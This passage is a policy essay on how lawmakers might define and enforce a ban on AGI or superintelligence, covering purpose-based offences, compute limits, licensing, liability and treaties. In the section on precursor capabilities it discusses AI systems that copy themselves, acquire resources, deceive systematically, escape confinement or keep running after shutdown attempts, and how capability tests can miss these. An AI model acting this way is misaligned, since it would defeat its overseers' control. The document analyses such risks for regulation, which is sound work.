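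TsviBT had already asked between five and ten people, some of whom knew about policy, and none had thought about how to design a ban. He suspected that they saw no political support for one and so no reason to design it. He thought a design might help create that support by giving campaigners something concrete to rally around and researchers who felt trapped in a race something to agree on. It might also reassure people working on other kinds of AI that the law would leave them alone.

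He offered three sample offences: writing an AGI, paying someone under a job description that explicitly mentions making AGIs, and conspiring to write one. He suggested that a statute replace "AGI" with a phrase such as computer programs that learn, perform tasks or answer questions "in full generality". He presented this as a layman's sketch. The three offences would work quite differently in court.

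A ban on writing AGI is probably the weakest kind, though it sounds the simplest. Like any law against a completed act, it applies only after somebody has succeeded. "Writing" is also a poor description of how modern AI is made, because its abilities come from training. In the United States, the ban would also face a constitutional challenge. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but that the government may regulate code for what it does if it has a good enough reason.

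Paying someone to try to build AGI is an easy offence to prove, because the job description is the evidence. An employer can avoid it just as easily by removing "AGI" from the advertisement. The offence would be useful because it would prevent open recruitment.

Conspiracy law applies at the earliest stage of a plan because the crime is the agreement itself, though many American statutes also require the prosecutor to prove one step towards carrying it out. Attempt usually requires intent and a substantial step. The plan doesn't have to succeed in either case, and a defendant usually can't escape conviction by showing that it never could have. This matters for AGI because experts disagree about which methods would work. A jury would only need to decide whether Lantern was trying to build AGI, not whether its next model, or the one after it, would really have been AGI.

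### Does criminal law already do this?

TsviBT mainly argued that courts judge hidden states of mind every day. Whether a killing is murder depends on what the killer intended and believed, so a crime of trying to build AGI would not be strange merely because it depends on what a developer intends.

The comparison with murder has another weakness, besides Hernandez's worry about the harm a court's mistake could do. A killing is nearly always serious whatever the killer intended, and intention mostly decides how serious. Under a purpose-based ban, intention would turn ordinary work, such as cleaning data or renting computers, into a crime. Some existing offences work this way. Section 5 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to engage in any conduct in preparation for an act of terrorism, and buying fertiliser can qualify if the buyer means to make a bomb. TsviBT's own example was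 a company that hires nuclear scientists to blow up a city. He hoped the police would close the company long before it obtained any uranium.

In those cases, though, everyone understands the forbidden aim, and people who want to kill strangers rarely present that aim as a legitimate business. AGI developers hold a wide range of views about what they are building and generally believe it will do good. Their belief is no defence if the law forbids the aim itself, but it makes a jury's job harder. The statute would also have to specify which aim it forbids. An engineer who wants to build a machine that does most office work is trying to build AGI under OpenAI's 2018 definition, but may not be under the ten-ability definition of Hendrycks and colleagues. A purpose-based rule therefore still needs a definition of AGI, even though no one has to test the finished system against it.

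TsviBT's second argument was that a ban would slow the work by deterring researchers, even though people could physically evade it. He reasoned that researchers want to publish their ideas and want their society to see their work as good, or at least harmless. He also thought an FBI mandate to investigate attempts at AGI might be enough to frighten people off, even if the FBI had to charge them with a loosely related crime.

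Something like this happened in 2019 to the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who had edited the genes of human embryos from which children were born. China had guidelines against this but no specific criminal offence, and a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously. But neither the guidelines nor the foreseeable disapproval had stopped him, and the court punished him after the children were born.

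Encryption software is a less encouraging precedent for a ban. In the 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but programmers exported it anyway, many of them proudly. Some printed the source code in a book, shipped it abroad and had volunteers scan it back into a computer. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy cite the researcher Seth Baum's warning that an outright ban on dangerous AI could backfire in this way, by drawing attention to the work and attracting people who enjoy breaking rules. Baum preferred to build a stigma against dangerous designs within the profession.

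How well a ban would deter people probably depends on how many people and how much money it takes to build AGI. One programmer could export encryption, but training a leading model in 2024 took hundreds of specialists and a great deal of capital, and neither a pension fund nor a cloud provider would knowingly finance a crime. Banks, landlords and insurers could therefore enforce much of a ban by refusing to serve developers, without a single trial. This deterrent would weaken if a small group could afford to build AGI. A ban could also change who does the work, since the people who worry most about safety may be the first to leave an illegal field.

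### Testing a purpose-based ban

Suppose that a country makes it a crime to direct AI research or training with the aim of building AGI. In the first months, prosecutors would have an easy case against Lantern, the chatbot company whose charter commits it to that aim. Companies have stated the aim openly because it was legal and impressed people. The Future of Life Institute noted in 2023 that AGI was the stated goal of many commercial laboratories. Prosecutors could also use Lantern's job advertisements and investor presentations as evidence.

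After the ban, Lantern's lawyers would rewrite all of these documents, and the old versions would prove only what Lantern wanted before the law changed. Prosecutors could also look at emails, testimony, the goals that managers set for their teams, and bonuses tied to particular abilities. If Lantern needs $20 billion for a training run, it has to tell investors what the money will buy, and an office assistant may not justify the sum. If it privately promises more, it creates evidence against itself, and if it misleads investors, it risks prosecution for fraud. A company that already has enough money, or whose ordinary products justify the spending, would not face this problem.

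A ban on the attempt would also raise the question of whose aim counts. A founder may hope to build AGI while most of the engineers just want the chatbot to stop making mistakes. The law could focus on the people who made the decisions, as fraud law does, but this would leave open the case of a board divided about the company's purpose.

Lantern might then call its system a tool for science. TsviBT foresaw this and said that the definition would have to cover a "generalist scientist tool-AI", even if its makers claimed that it could only think and not act. A statute could define AGI by planned abilities rather than labels, so that any machine meant to do research in every field would count. That would close the loophole but bring back the problem that Goertzel and Pitt described, because the court would have to decide how general a planned tool must be to be banned. TsviBT's phrase about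 answering questions in full generality might cover an ordinary chatbot, which will try to answer almost any question.

Officials also tend to interpret such categories in a project's favor when they value the work. In 2014 the US government paused funding for certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health let the virologist Ralph Baric continue a coronavirus project after concluding that the pause didn't cover it. That decision may well have been correct, but an agency that wanted a general AI scientist for cancer research would face the same choice, with stronger reasons to find that the ban didn't apply.

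A more serious problem is that somebody might build AGI without trying to. Larger training runs have produced abilities that nobody planned. If Lantern sincerely tries to build a better office assistant and the result can do the work of a scientist, a general and an accountant, it has not broken a law that depends on intent. Lantern and its competitors could all reach the forbidden system through a series of lawful improvements.

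Supporters of a purpose-based ban could reply that criminal law recognises recklessness as well as intention. A driver who races through a town can be reckless without wanting to hit anyone. The statute could likewise punish developers who consciously disregard a substantial risk that their system will turn out to be AGI, and could require them to stop and report when warning signs appear. This is a good reply, but it changes the kind of law, because a prosecutor can show that Lantern disregarded a risk only with evidence of how large the risk was, which means tests of ability or limits on computing power. The purpose-based rule therefore seems unable to deal with accidental AGI without another kind of definition.

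A criminal ban would also fail to stop secret state projects, because a government that wants AGI can exempt its own agencies or decline to prosecute them. Only a treaty could bind such a government. Goertzel and Pitt thought a treaty could be worse than none, because other countries can detect a nuclear test from a distance but would struggle to notice an AGI project. Work might then move from cooperative countries to "rogue nations" that care less about safety. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy expected states to seek AGI for an advantage over rivals, and thought amateurs and criminals might try to build it too.

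TsviBT had partly answered this by asking for the most forceful feasible ban without requiring that it be fully enforceable. A law that stopped Lantern and its commercial rivals would have stopped the developers who were furthest ahead in 2024, and a secret project would have had to work without their published research. The value of that delay depends on who would be second, which a purpose-based law does not address.

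### Chemical weapons and cloning

Two existing prohibitions give some idea of how purpose-based rules work in practice. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon largely by purpose. Under Article II, toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack. Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion. The Convention's drafters chose it because many dangerous chemicals have ordinary uses. For example, the chlorine that killed soldiers in the First World War is also used to purify drinking water.

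The criterion has worked well for new inventions. In 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent, which was not on the Convention's lists of chemicals. It still counted as a chemical weapon because of what the attackers meant to do with it, and the member states added Novichok agents to the lists the following year. A ban on only the listed substances would not have covered it. This is the best argument for purpose-based definitions of AGI, since nobody can list in advance the methods that might produce it.

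But the Convention also requires, in Article II, that the types and quantities of a chemical be consistent with the permitted purpose, so a state can't keep tonnes of nerve agent and call it medical research. The lists determine what states must declare, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit the sites. By July 2023 the organisation had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. The Convention has been less successful at preventing use. Syria joined in 2013, and the organisation's investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018.

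The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also defines its target by purpose, banning germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme for about two decades.

A court can also narrow a purpose-based rule that covers too much. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, smeared irritating chemicals on the door handle and letterbox of a woman who was having an affair with her husband, and the woman burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The wording arguably covered her, since she had used a toxic chemical for a purpose that was not peaceful. After years of litigation, the Supreme Court ruled in *Bond v. United States* (2014) that Congress had not meant the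 statute to reach such a local crime.

The comparison with AGI is weakest on quantities. A company that claims to make pesticide but stores a nerve agent has the wrong chemical for its stated purpose. An AI regulator could similarly ask why a company needs 10²⁵ FLOP to train a program that reads invoices. That question might expose a crude lie, but it wouldn't expose Lantern, because a very good office assistant is lawful and plausibly needs as much computing power as an attempt at AGI.

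Human cloning is the other precedent, and the Future of Life Institute listed it in 2023 among technologies that society had paused. National laws define the offence differently. France's penal code defines it by purpose, and punishes an intervention aimed at the birth of a child genetically identical to another person, living or dead, with up to 30 years in prison. Britain's Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 made it a crime to place in a woman a human embryo created by any means other than fertilisation, whatever the purpose.

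Britain passed that law in a hurry because of a definition. A 1990 statute regulating embryos described them in terms of fertilisation, then the only known way to make one. Cloning doesn't involve fertilisation, and in November 2001 a judge ruled that the statute didn't cover cloned embryos. Parliament closed the gap within weeks. Higher courts later reversed the judge, reasoning that Parliament would have wanted the 1990 statute to cover cloned embryos. An AGI law that described today's training methods could similarly fail to cover new ones, and legislators might not have weeks to fix it.

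No cloned child has ever been confirmed. A company called Clonaid announced one in December 2002 but never offered proof. Laws against human cloning are only part of the reason. Cloning mammals is difficult and often produces sick animals, and cloning people would earn a clinic little money even where it was legal. By contrast, rich companies have declared AGI their aim, and they can sell each advance towards it.

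Cloning also has a clear line for the law to use. Scientists in several countries may legally create cloned embryos for research, and the serious crime begins when somebody tries to start a pregnancy. Laboratories do not reach that stage by accident, and a birth would be hard to hide for long. AI research has no such stage between lawful and forbidden experiments. Even with this advantage for cloning, countries at the United Nations failed to agree on a binding treaty. Nearly all opposed cloned babies, but they disagreed about whether to ban research on cloned embryos as well, and in 2005 they settled for a non-binding declaration.

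### Stop AI's permanent ban

By the end of 2024, protesters were asking for more than TsviBT had outlined. Stop AI, a group that practises non-violent civil disobedience and has barricaded the entrances of AI companies, wants governments to ban AGI permanently. It defines AGI as an AI that is generally more intelligent and economically productive than any one human across all domains. The group argues that no experiment can prove such a system would stay safe forever, so a condition for lifting the ban could never be met. Few technologies could meet that standard, but Stop AI would reply that AGI needs a stricter one than most because it could kill everyone.

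This definition describes what the group fears, but its demands to governments set a much lower threshold. It wants them to shut down, destroy and forbid all "general-purpose" models, which it currently defines as any with abilities equal to or greater than GPT-4's. Its concern is that a model able to learn tasks nobody programmed might eventually automate AI research. The proposal also includes rules based on purpose, under which governments would disband companies devoted to creating general-purpose AI and cut off computer hardware to any company that tried to build it.

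To make the ban measurable, Stop AI would first prohibit neural networks trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, its estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4. It expects better methods to make that limit obsolete, so it would then lower the limit to 10¹² FLOP, ten trillion times lower. The group says this would still permit some specialised tools and compares the limit to the power of IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

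The comparison confuses operations per second with total operations. Watson could perform about 80 trillion operations every second, so it would have used up the allowance in an eightieth of a second. Training takes about six operations per adjustable number each time a network processes an example. A tiny network with 100,000 such numbers, trained to read handwritten digits by going through 60,000 images 30 times, would therefore need about 1.1 × 10¹² FLOP and would be illegal. Stop AI accepts that a rapid phase-out might cause infrastructure to collapse and considers that better than extinction, but a legislator who agreed with the group about AGI would still have to justify to voters a ban on software that reads postcodes.

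## 2025: banning AGI by its traits, its outcome or its dangerous abilities

The Future of Life Institute left AGI undefined in its 2023 letter. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by its executive director, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, tried to define AGI precisely enough to regulate. Aguirre rejected the usual term "human-level AI" because people vary too much in any skill for there to be one human level, and because a machine may be far better than people at arithmetic and much worse at planning. He instead defined AGI by the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence.

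Aguirre calls a system strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or take complex actions in the real world without much human oversight, or if somebody could easily make it do so. It is strong in generality if it handles a wide range of tasks, including some it wasn't trained for, and can learn new ones. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best, which for a general system means a broad range of tasks. He worries about the combination because people have all three traits, so a machine with all three could replace a person completely. A machine that lacks one of them still needs somebody to direct it, correct it or do the rest of the job.

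He would regulate systems by how many of these traits they have. The table shows his scheme, with examples based on those he gives for each trait. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.

| Strong traits | Examples | To train it | To deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Siri, Apple's voice assistant | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; a self-driving car; GPT-4 | No requirement | Depends on the risk; possibly a safety case |
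| Two | MuZero, which learns games without knowing the rules | Register with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Three | AGI | Get a safety plan approved first | A safety case that guarantees a low risk of major harm, and a permanent off switch |
| Any number, above the computing limits | None known in March 2025 | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre's scheme would not ban AGI, although he writes of closing the gates to it. A developer could build a system with all three traits if a national authority approved the safety plan. Only systems above his limits on computing power would be illegal, until countries agreed to raise the limits. He says that a prohibition needs a clear definition, and that no existing definition of AGI would get everyone to agree on whether it had arrived. He therefore made the outright ban a numerical limit aimed at superintelligence,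 and proposed to control AGI through licences and lawsuits.

The limits are 10²⁷ FLOP for training, more than any developer was known to have used, and 10²⁰ operations per second for running a system. He wants the speed limit because people can't supervise a machine that thinks much faster than they do. By his rough estimates, a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second to produce text as fast as a person thinks, so the limit would let it run at least 10,000 times faster than that. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, needed something like 10²⁰ operations per second to solve puzzles at human speed, so the limit would hold it to about human speed.

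Under Aguirre's accounting rules, a developer could not get around the limits by training a small model on a large model's answers. If Lantern used 10²⁴ FLOP to train a small model on answers from a model that took 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, Aguirre would add the two figures together, so the small model would be illegal too. He accepts that governments would have to lower the limits as training methods improved.

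### Which systems have all three traits

Aguirre uses two standards for AGI. In the body of his essay, "full" AGI must perform essentially all human intellectual tasks at least as well as top experts. He says that nothing yet meets this standard and that no single human would either. The scheme in the table requires only expert performance across a broad range of tasks, plus the other two traits.

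Under the easier standard, AGI may have existed when he published. He lists o3 as strong in intelligence, and it was at least as general as GPT-4. It was arguably autonomous too, since someone could easily set it up with tools to search the web, run programs and work through long problems. By 2026 the leading companies were selling general models that write software for hours with little supervision, and it is hard to say which of the traits these models lack. A statute based on the table would require government approval for most of the companies' flagship products, while one based on "full" AGI might not cover any of them.

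The scheme also covers some harmless software. MuZero, which plays chess and Ms. Pac-Man, is general and very capable, so its developer would have to register it and pay for independent audits before releasing it.

The scheme would most benefit systems deliberately built without one of the traits. AlphaFold is expert at only one kind of problem, and a self-driving car makes its own decisions but only about driving. A general, expert system that only answers questions is a harder case, because outsiders can add software that turns its answers into actions, as programmers did to GPT-4 in 2023 with a free program called AutoGPT. Aguirre anticipates this problem by asking whether a system stays passive "even under modest modification", but he concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. If so, few powerful general systems would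 qualify as passive, and the scheme would mostly protect narrow ones.

Developers must get approval before they start training AGI, but a feature added after training can turn an existing system into AGI. If Lantern trained an expert chatbot, registered it as a system with two traits and then added a feature that lets it book travel and pay invoices, Lantern would have built AGI without the required approval. A cautious lawyer would tell Lantern to apply before training the chatbot.

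### Liability in place of a ban

Because licensing takes years to set up, Aguirre would begin with the courts. Anyone who built or ran a system with all three traits would face strict liability, which means they would have to pay for the harm it caused even if they had not been careless. American courts already apply this rule to people who use explosives or keep wild animals. Everyone who helped produce the system would share the liability, and executives who were grossly negligent would be personally liable, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A judge could also order a developer to stop.

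A developer could escape strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably under control, or that it used little computing power. The cut-off for computing power could be as high as 10²⁶ FLOP for training, a tenth of the legal limit. Lantern's planned model would use 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 25 times less than that cut-off. Lantern could therefore avoid strict liability just by reporting the model's computing power, even if the model had all three traits.

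Aguirre expects that companies facing these penalties would decide not to build AGI until they could make it safe. The penalties would deter a company that shared his view of the danger, but not one that was convinced its system was harmless, because it would expect to pay nothing. He says that liability is ultimately the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks to the public, and that regulators would have to take over.

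### Outcomes and fines

Other campaigners proposed banning anything AI companies might build that could lead to human extinction, whatever its traits. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, published in September 2025, the lawyer Katalina Hernandez objected that nobody would be left to enforce such a rule after an extinction.

That is true of a rule that applies only after the outcome has happened, but legislators often forbid a risk. From 1930, British law made it a crime to drive when too drunk to control the car. Prosecutors had to prove that a driver had been incapable, and doctors disagreed in court about what that meant. In 1967 Parliament added a fixed limit of 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood. By then, researchers in Grand Rapids, Michigan, had compared thousands of drivers who had crashed with thousands who hadn't, so legislators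 knew roughly how dangerous it was to drive at that limit. Hernandez wants AI law to make the same change, from forbidding a vague danger to forbidding a measurable sign of it. This is difficult because nobody can collect data on human extinction as the researchers did on crashes.

She also wants developers to be liable whatever they intended, and gives three precedents. European data protection authorities can fine a company for poor security before any breach, European manufacturers must pay for harm caused by defective products however careful they were, and American exporters break the law if they supply restricted software without a licence, whatever their intent. These precedents support a ban backed by prison less well than she suggests. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a data protection fine requires at least negligence, and American courts can impose a criminal sentence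 on an exporter only if prosecutors show that the exporter broke the rules wilfully.

Hernandez expects governments to copy the European Union's AI Act, which relies on fines, and fears that companies would treat the fines as a cost of doing business. The Act's highest fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is more. If Lantern earned $10 billion a year and spent $20 billion on a training run, the maximum fine would be $700 million, adding 3.5 per cent to the cost of the run. European authorities can also order a product off the market, which would hurt most companies more than a fine. But such an order would have little effect on a developer that kept its system in-house and used it for research.

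### Plutonium and precursor capabilities

Hernandez proposes that legislators ban precursor capabilities instead of outcomes. Her examples, which are not meant as a complete list, are an AI's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale and deceive systematically. She compares these capabilities to the arms control figures for plutonium, enriched uranium and missiles, which she describes as thresholds for a ban.

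In practice, those figures guide inspections and export controls rather than limit what countries may own. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, uses 8 kilograms as the amount of plutonium from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, so its inspectors need to be able to detect a theft that small. A country may legally own far more, and Japan has over 40 tonnes. The missile limits come from a voluntary 1987 arrangement in which countries restrict exports of missiles that reach those limits but can keep their own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which does forbid most countries to make nuclear weapons, doesn't define "nuclear weapon".

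Nuclear law therefore combines a loosely worded ban with exact figures for inspectors. An AGI law could do the same, and its drafters would not need a perfect definition of AGI as long as inspectors knew when to investigate. But loose wording works in the nuclear ban because everyone can recognise a nuclear weapon, whereas experts who have studied the same AI system disagree about whether it is AGI.

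The nuclear numbers were also a matter of judgment. The agency's figure is higher than the roughly 6 kilograms of plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb because it allows for material lost in manufacturing. An AI regulator shouldn't have to wait for a perfect threshold either.

Plutonium is an ingredient, however, and its nearest equivalent in AI is computing power. Hernandez warns that policymakers left to themselves would choose limits on computing power because it is easy to measure, and that companies would then find ways around them. Yet her plutonium and uranium figures are also limits on an easily measured ingredient. The missile limits are closer to what she wants, since they are based on what a missile can do. But nobody can yet work out a model's abilities from its design in the way that an engineer can estimate a missile's range from its size and fuel.

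Dangerous abilities are hard to measure. Suppose a law banned any AI system that can copy itself to another computer without human help. The Morris worm, a program written by a graduate student, spread to thousands of machines this way in 1988, so the definition would have to be narrower. Drafters might limit the ban to systems that can find a new computer, pay for it and keep running after their owner tries to shut them down. To test for this, inspectors would need a safe copy of the internet, a time limit, a budget for the system to spend and a rule about partial success.

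The inspectors would also need to run many trials. If a system succeeds in one attempt out of 20 on average, 20 independent trials would produce no success about 36 per cent of the time, and the inspectors would clear it. With 100 trials, the chance of missing the ability would fall to about 0.6 per cent. Users of a popular system, by comparison, might make a million attempts in a week. If a model fails a test, the reason may only be that the inspectors connected it to worse software than somebody else will, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores suggest.

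Deception and acquiring resources are even harder to define. A ban on them could cover a poker program that bluffs or a trading program that makes money. A legislature could exempt such programs by limiting the ban to general systems, but a court would then have to decide what "general" means, and banning precursor capabilities was supposed to avoid that problem.

Inspectors can detect missing plutonium by weighing it, but they can't detect a copied AI model in the same way because the original stays in place. Aguirre also points out that software can cross borders at almost no cost. He thinks AI chips could be easier to control than uranium, because only a few companies can make them and those companies could build in locks that stop the chips working without permission. This strengthens the case for counting chips, but it does little to make a model's abilities easier to measure.

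Precursor capabilities still have one advantage over any definition of AGI, because they can appear before a system meets it. A system might learn to copy itself and hide from its owners while still bad at most office work. Aguirre also suggests forbidding AI that replicates and evolves, escapes confinement or improves itself autonomously. Regulators could test for these dangers without agreeing on what general intelligence is, though a list will always leave something out, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists left out Novichok.

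### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched a much shorter proposal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the work. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

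The signatories had very little else in common. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also lists Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Transformer's parent organisation receives money from the institute. Five Nobel laureates signed, as did Mike Mullen, formerly America's most senior military officer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Trump administration did not share their concern, and the director of its science office had recently dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

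A preamble defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower standard by requiring the system to outperform all humans at only "most" such tasks. A system that beat every person alive at 70 tasks out of 100 and lost at the other 30 would be superintelligent under the press release's definition but not the preamble's. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) lowered the standard again by reporting that the signatories wanted to suspend work on AGI.

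Signatories also disagreed about whether the statement called for a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in the press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Both readings are possible because the wording leaves open who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, how many of them would have to agree, and how to measure public support. The institute did publish a poll on the subject the same day. The phrase "will be done safely" is also more demanding than "can be done safely", because scientists could agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that a particular company would use it.

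### What campaigners gained and lost by naming superintelligence

The institute asked for a ban on superintelligence, which almost nobody was selling, so people who liked their chatbots could sign, as could researchers who wanted AI to cure diseases. A call to ban AGI would have immediately drawn the campaign into the argument among companies and commentators about whether AGI had already arrived, whereas hardly anyone claimed that superintelligence had. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that many of the fiercest critics didn't expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts the ban would barely affect AI development in that time.

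The choice also fitted Aguirre's scheme, which would prohibit superintelligence and regulate AGI. But the statement includes only the prohibition. A government could adopt it in full and still let companies build AGI without a licence, a safety case or any special liability. Companies could then use their AGI to design the superintelligence that the law forbids.

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the institute, had talked to many of the initial signatories and found that they signed for different reasons. Mullen saw loss of control as a threat to national security, Bannon worried that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders thought that superintelligence would damage human dignity. The statement did the least for signatories who feared for jobs. A system that was as good as a bookkeeper and cheaper could put the bookkeeper out of work without outperforming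 everyone at everything, and nothing in the statement would prevent that.

The term "superintelligence" is still in use. In July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Setting a date avoids having to decide when scientists have reached a consensus, but someone would still have to decide which systems to delay.

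### Ball and Tegmark

Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objected to the statement as soon as it came out. According to Mowshowitz, Ball said he would have stayed silent if the signatories had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence, but the condition for lifting the ban bothered him. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed the condition was there to win over people like Ball.

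Ball explained his position in November in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate that Shapira hosted. He argued that researchers would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. Under a ban, he said, only an approved group could do this, and that group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. He thought tyranny was a more likely disaster than extinction.

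Ball also argued that a ban would need a statutory definition, and that any definition would cover things people want. He described a system he expected by about 2030. It would have solved the great open problems of mathematics and made a century of progress in some sciences in five or ten years. It would write better code and legal arguments than anyone alive, and it would speed up AI research. Ball saw nothing inherently dangerous in such a system, but asked how a definition of superintelligence could exclude it.

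The machine Ball describes might well not meet the preamble's definition, because it could do all of that and still be poor at running a company, winning over a hostile crowd or planning a war. Ball uses the word more loosely than the signatories did. He told 80,000 Hours that AlphaFold was a "narrow" superintelligence, yet no reasonable reading of the statement would ban AlphaFold. His example is better evidence of a disagreement about danger, since he sees a machine that speeds up AI research as a benefit, while many supporters of a ban want to prevent such a machine.

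Tegmark surprised Ball by agreeing that the law shouldn't define superintelligence. He proposed that it instead name the harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require companies to show independent experts that their systems won't cause them. He compared this to how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. As a warning he cited thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that, he said, had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. In fact, the drug harmed at least 10,000 babies worldwide but fewer than 20 in the United States. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve it there, so the true story supports Tegmark's argument much better than his version does.

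This is an outcome-based rule, but it avoids Hernandez's objection by putting the burden of proof on the company. A company that couldn't make its case would not get permission, so the authorities wouldn't have to wait for a catastrophe or prove that one was coming. Ball pointed out that this makes the rule a licence rather than a ban. He remarked at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself.

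Medicines are an imperfect model because a dangerous pill does no harm in the laboratory, while Tegmark fears a system that could escape from one. Nuclear reactors, his other example, fit better because a company needs permission before it starts to build one. By his account, the company must first calculate that a meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can calculate this because they know how often pumps and valves fail.

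Ball doubted that anyone could do the same for AI. He said that aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for facts about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than proof that the plane will never crash, and that nobody knows what the equivalent facts would be for a system that can do almost anything. Ball put the chance that AI would take over and kill large numbers of people at around 0.01 per cent, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control, without regulation, at over 90 per cent. They were not answering quite the same question, but a panel of experts that included both of them would struggle to agree on whether a company had made its case.

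Ball's other worry was that the list of harms would grow. He said he wouldn't be especially concerned if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because he expected the justices to say no every time. But he thought a panel with union representatives might block a useful model because it threatened jobs. Tegmark agreed that this could happen, and said he would be happy to start with one requirement, a quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the American government.

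He defended the statement's vagueness as "not a bug, but a feature". In his view, people first agree that something is wrong, and that creates the political will for experts to work out the details. He had earlier given the example of child labour, which people opposed before anyone had written a legal definition of "child" or "labour". Ball had replied that child labour is far easier to regulate. But regulating it wasn't so easy at first. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills at a time when many families had no proof of a child's age. Doctors had to judge by strength and appearance, and one dentist recommended counting teeth. The law improved once the state began to register births. Still, it isn't clear that a machine has a true level of general intelligence in the way that a child has a true age, even when nobody can prove it.

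Tegmark's approach would still need a definition, because the law would have to say who must apply for permission. A company that makes spam filters, for example, shouldn't have to prove that they are safe. Tegmark would require proof whenever "plausible experts" think that a system could cause harm, but Lantern's lawyers would have to guess which experts count. Legislators could instead use a computing threshold or Aguirre's three traits. A mistake in the definition would do less damage than it would in a criminal ban, because a harmless company that was wrongly covered would have to file a safety case but would not have committed a crime.

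## November 2025 onwards: a draft treaty that limits computing power and research

Tegmark was content to let experts work out later what a ban on superintelligence would forbid. A month after his institute's statement, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty of fifteen articles, based mostly on things an inspector can count. Scher and colleagues present the draft as an example of the prohibition that the statement called for, and describe their figures as best guesses for negotiators to revise. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about superintelligence, the drafters add that they are "not well-versed in international law".

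### A presumption in place of a definition

The treaty does not define AGI. It defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". By itself, this would be an outcome-based rule that no inspector could test for. Inspectors don't have to, because under Article II, AI development that breaks the numerical limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". If Lantern, the invented chatbot company, went ahead with its training run of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, other governments would only have to compare that figure with the limit of 10²⁴ and wouldn't need the company's charter, emails or test scores.

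In effect, this is a purpose-based ban that uses a computing limit instead of evidence of purpose. It also covers developers who might build AGI by accident, since a company that wants only an office assistant has to stop at the same point as one that wants AGI. The presumption of intent suits a treaty, which binds governments. It would be harder to use when prosecuting a person in the United States, because the Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a judge may not tell a jury that the law presumes a defendant's intent. An American statute would probably make exceeding the limit a crime in itself.

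Scher and colleagues would have preferred a limit based on ability, but no one can predict a model's ability before training it. Their precedent for a numerical cap is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty hindered work on larger warheads without requiring the two countries to agree on which warheads were too terrible to build.

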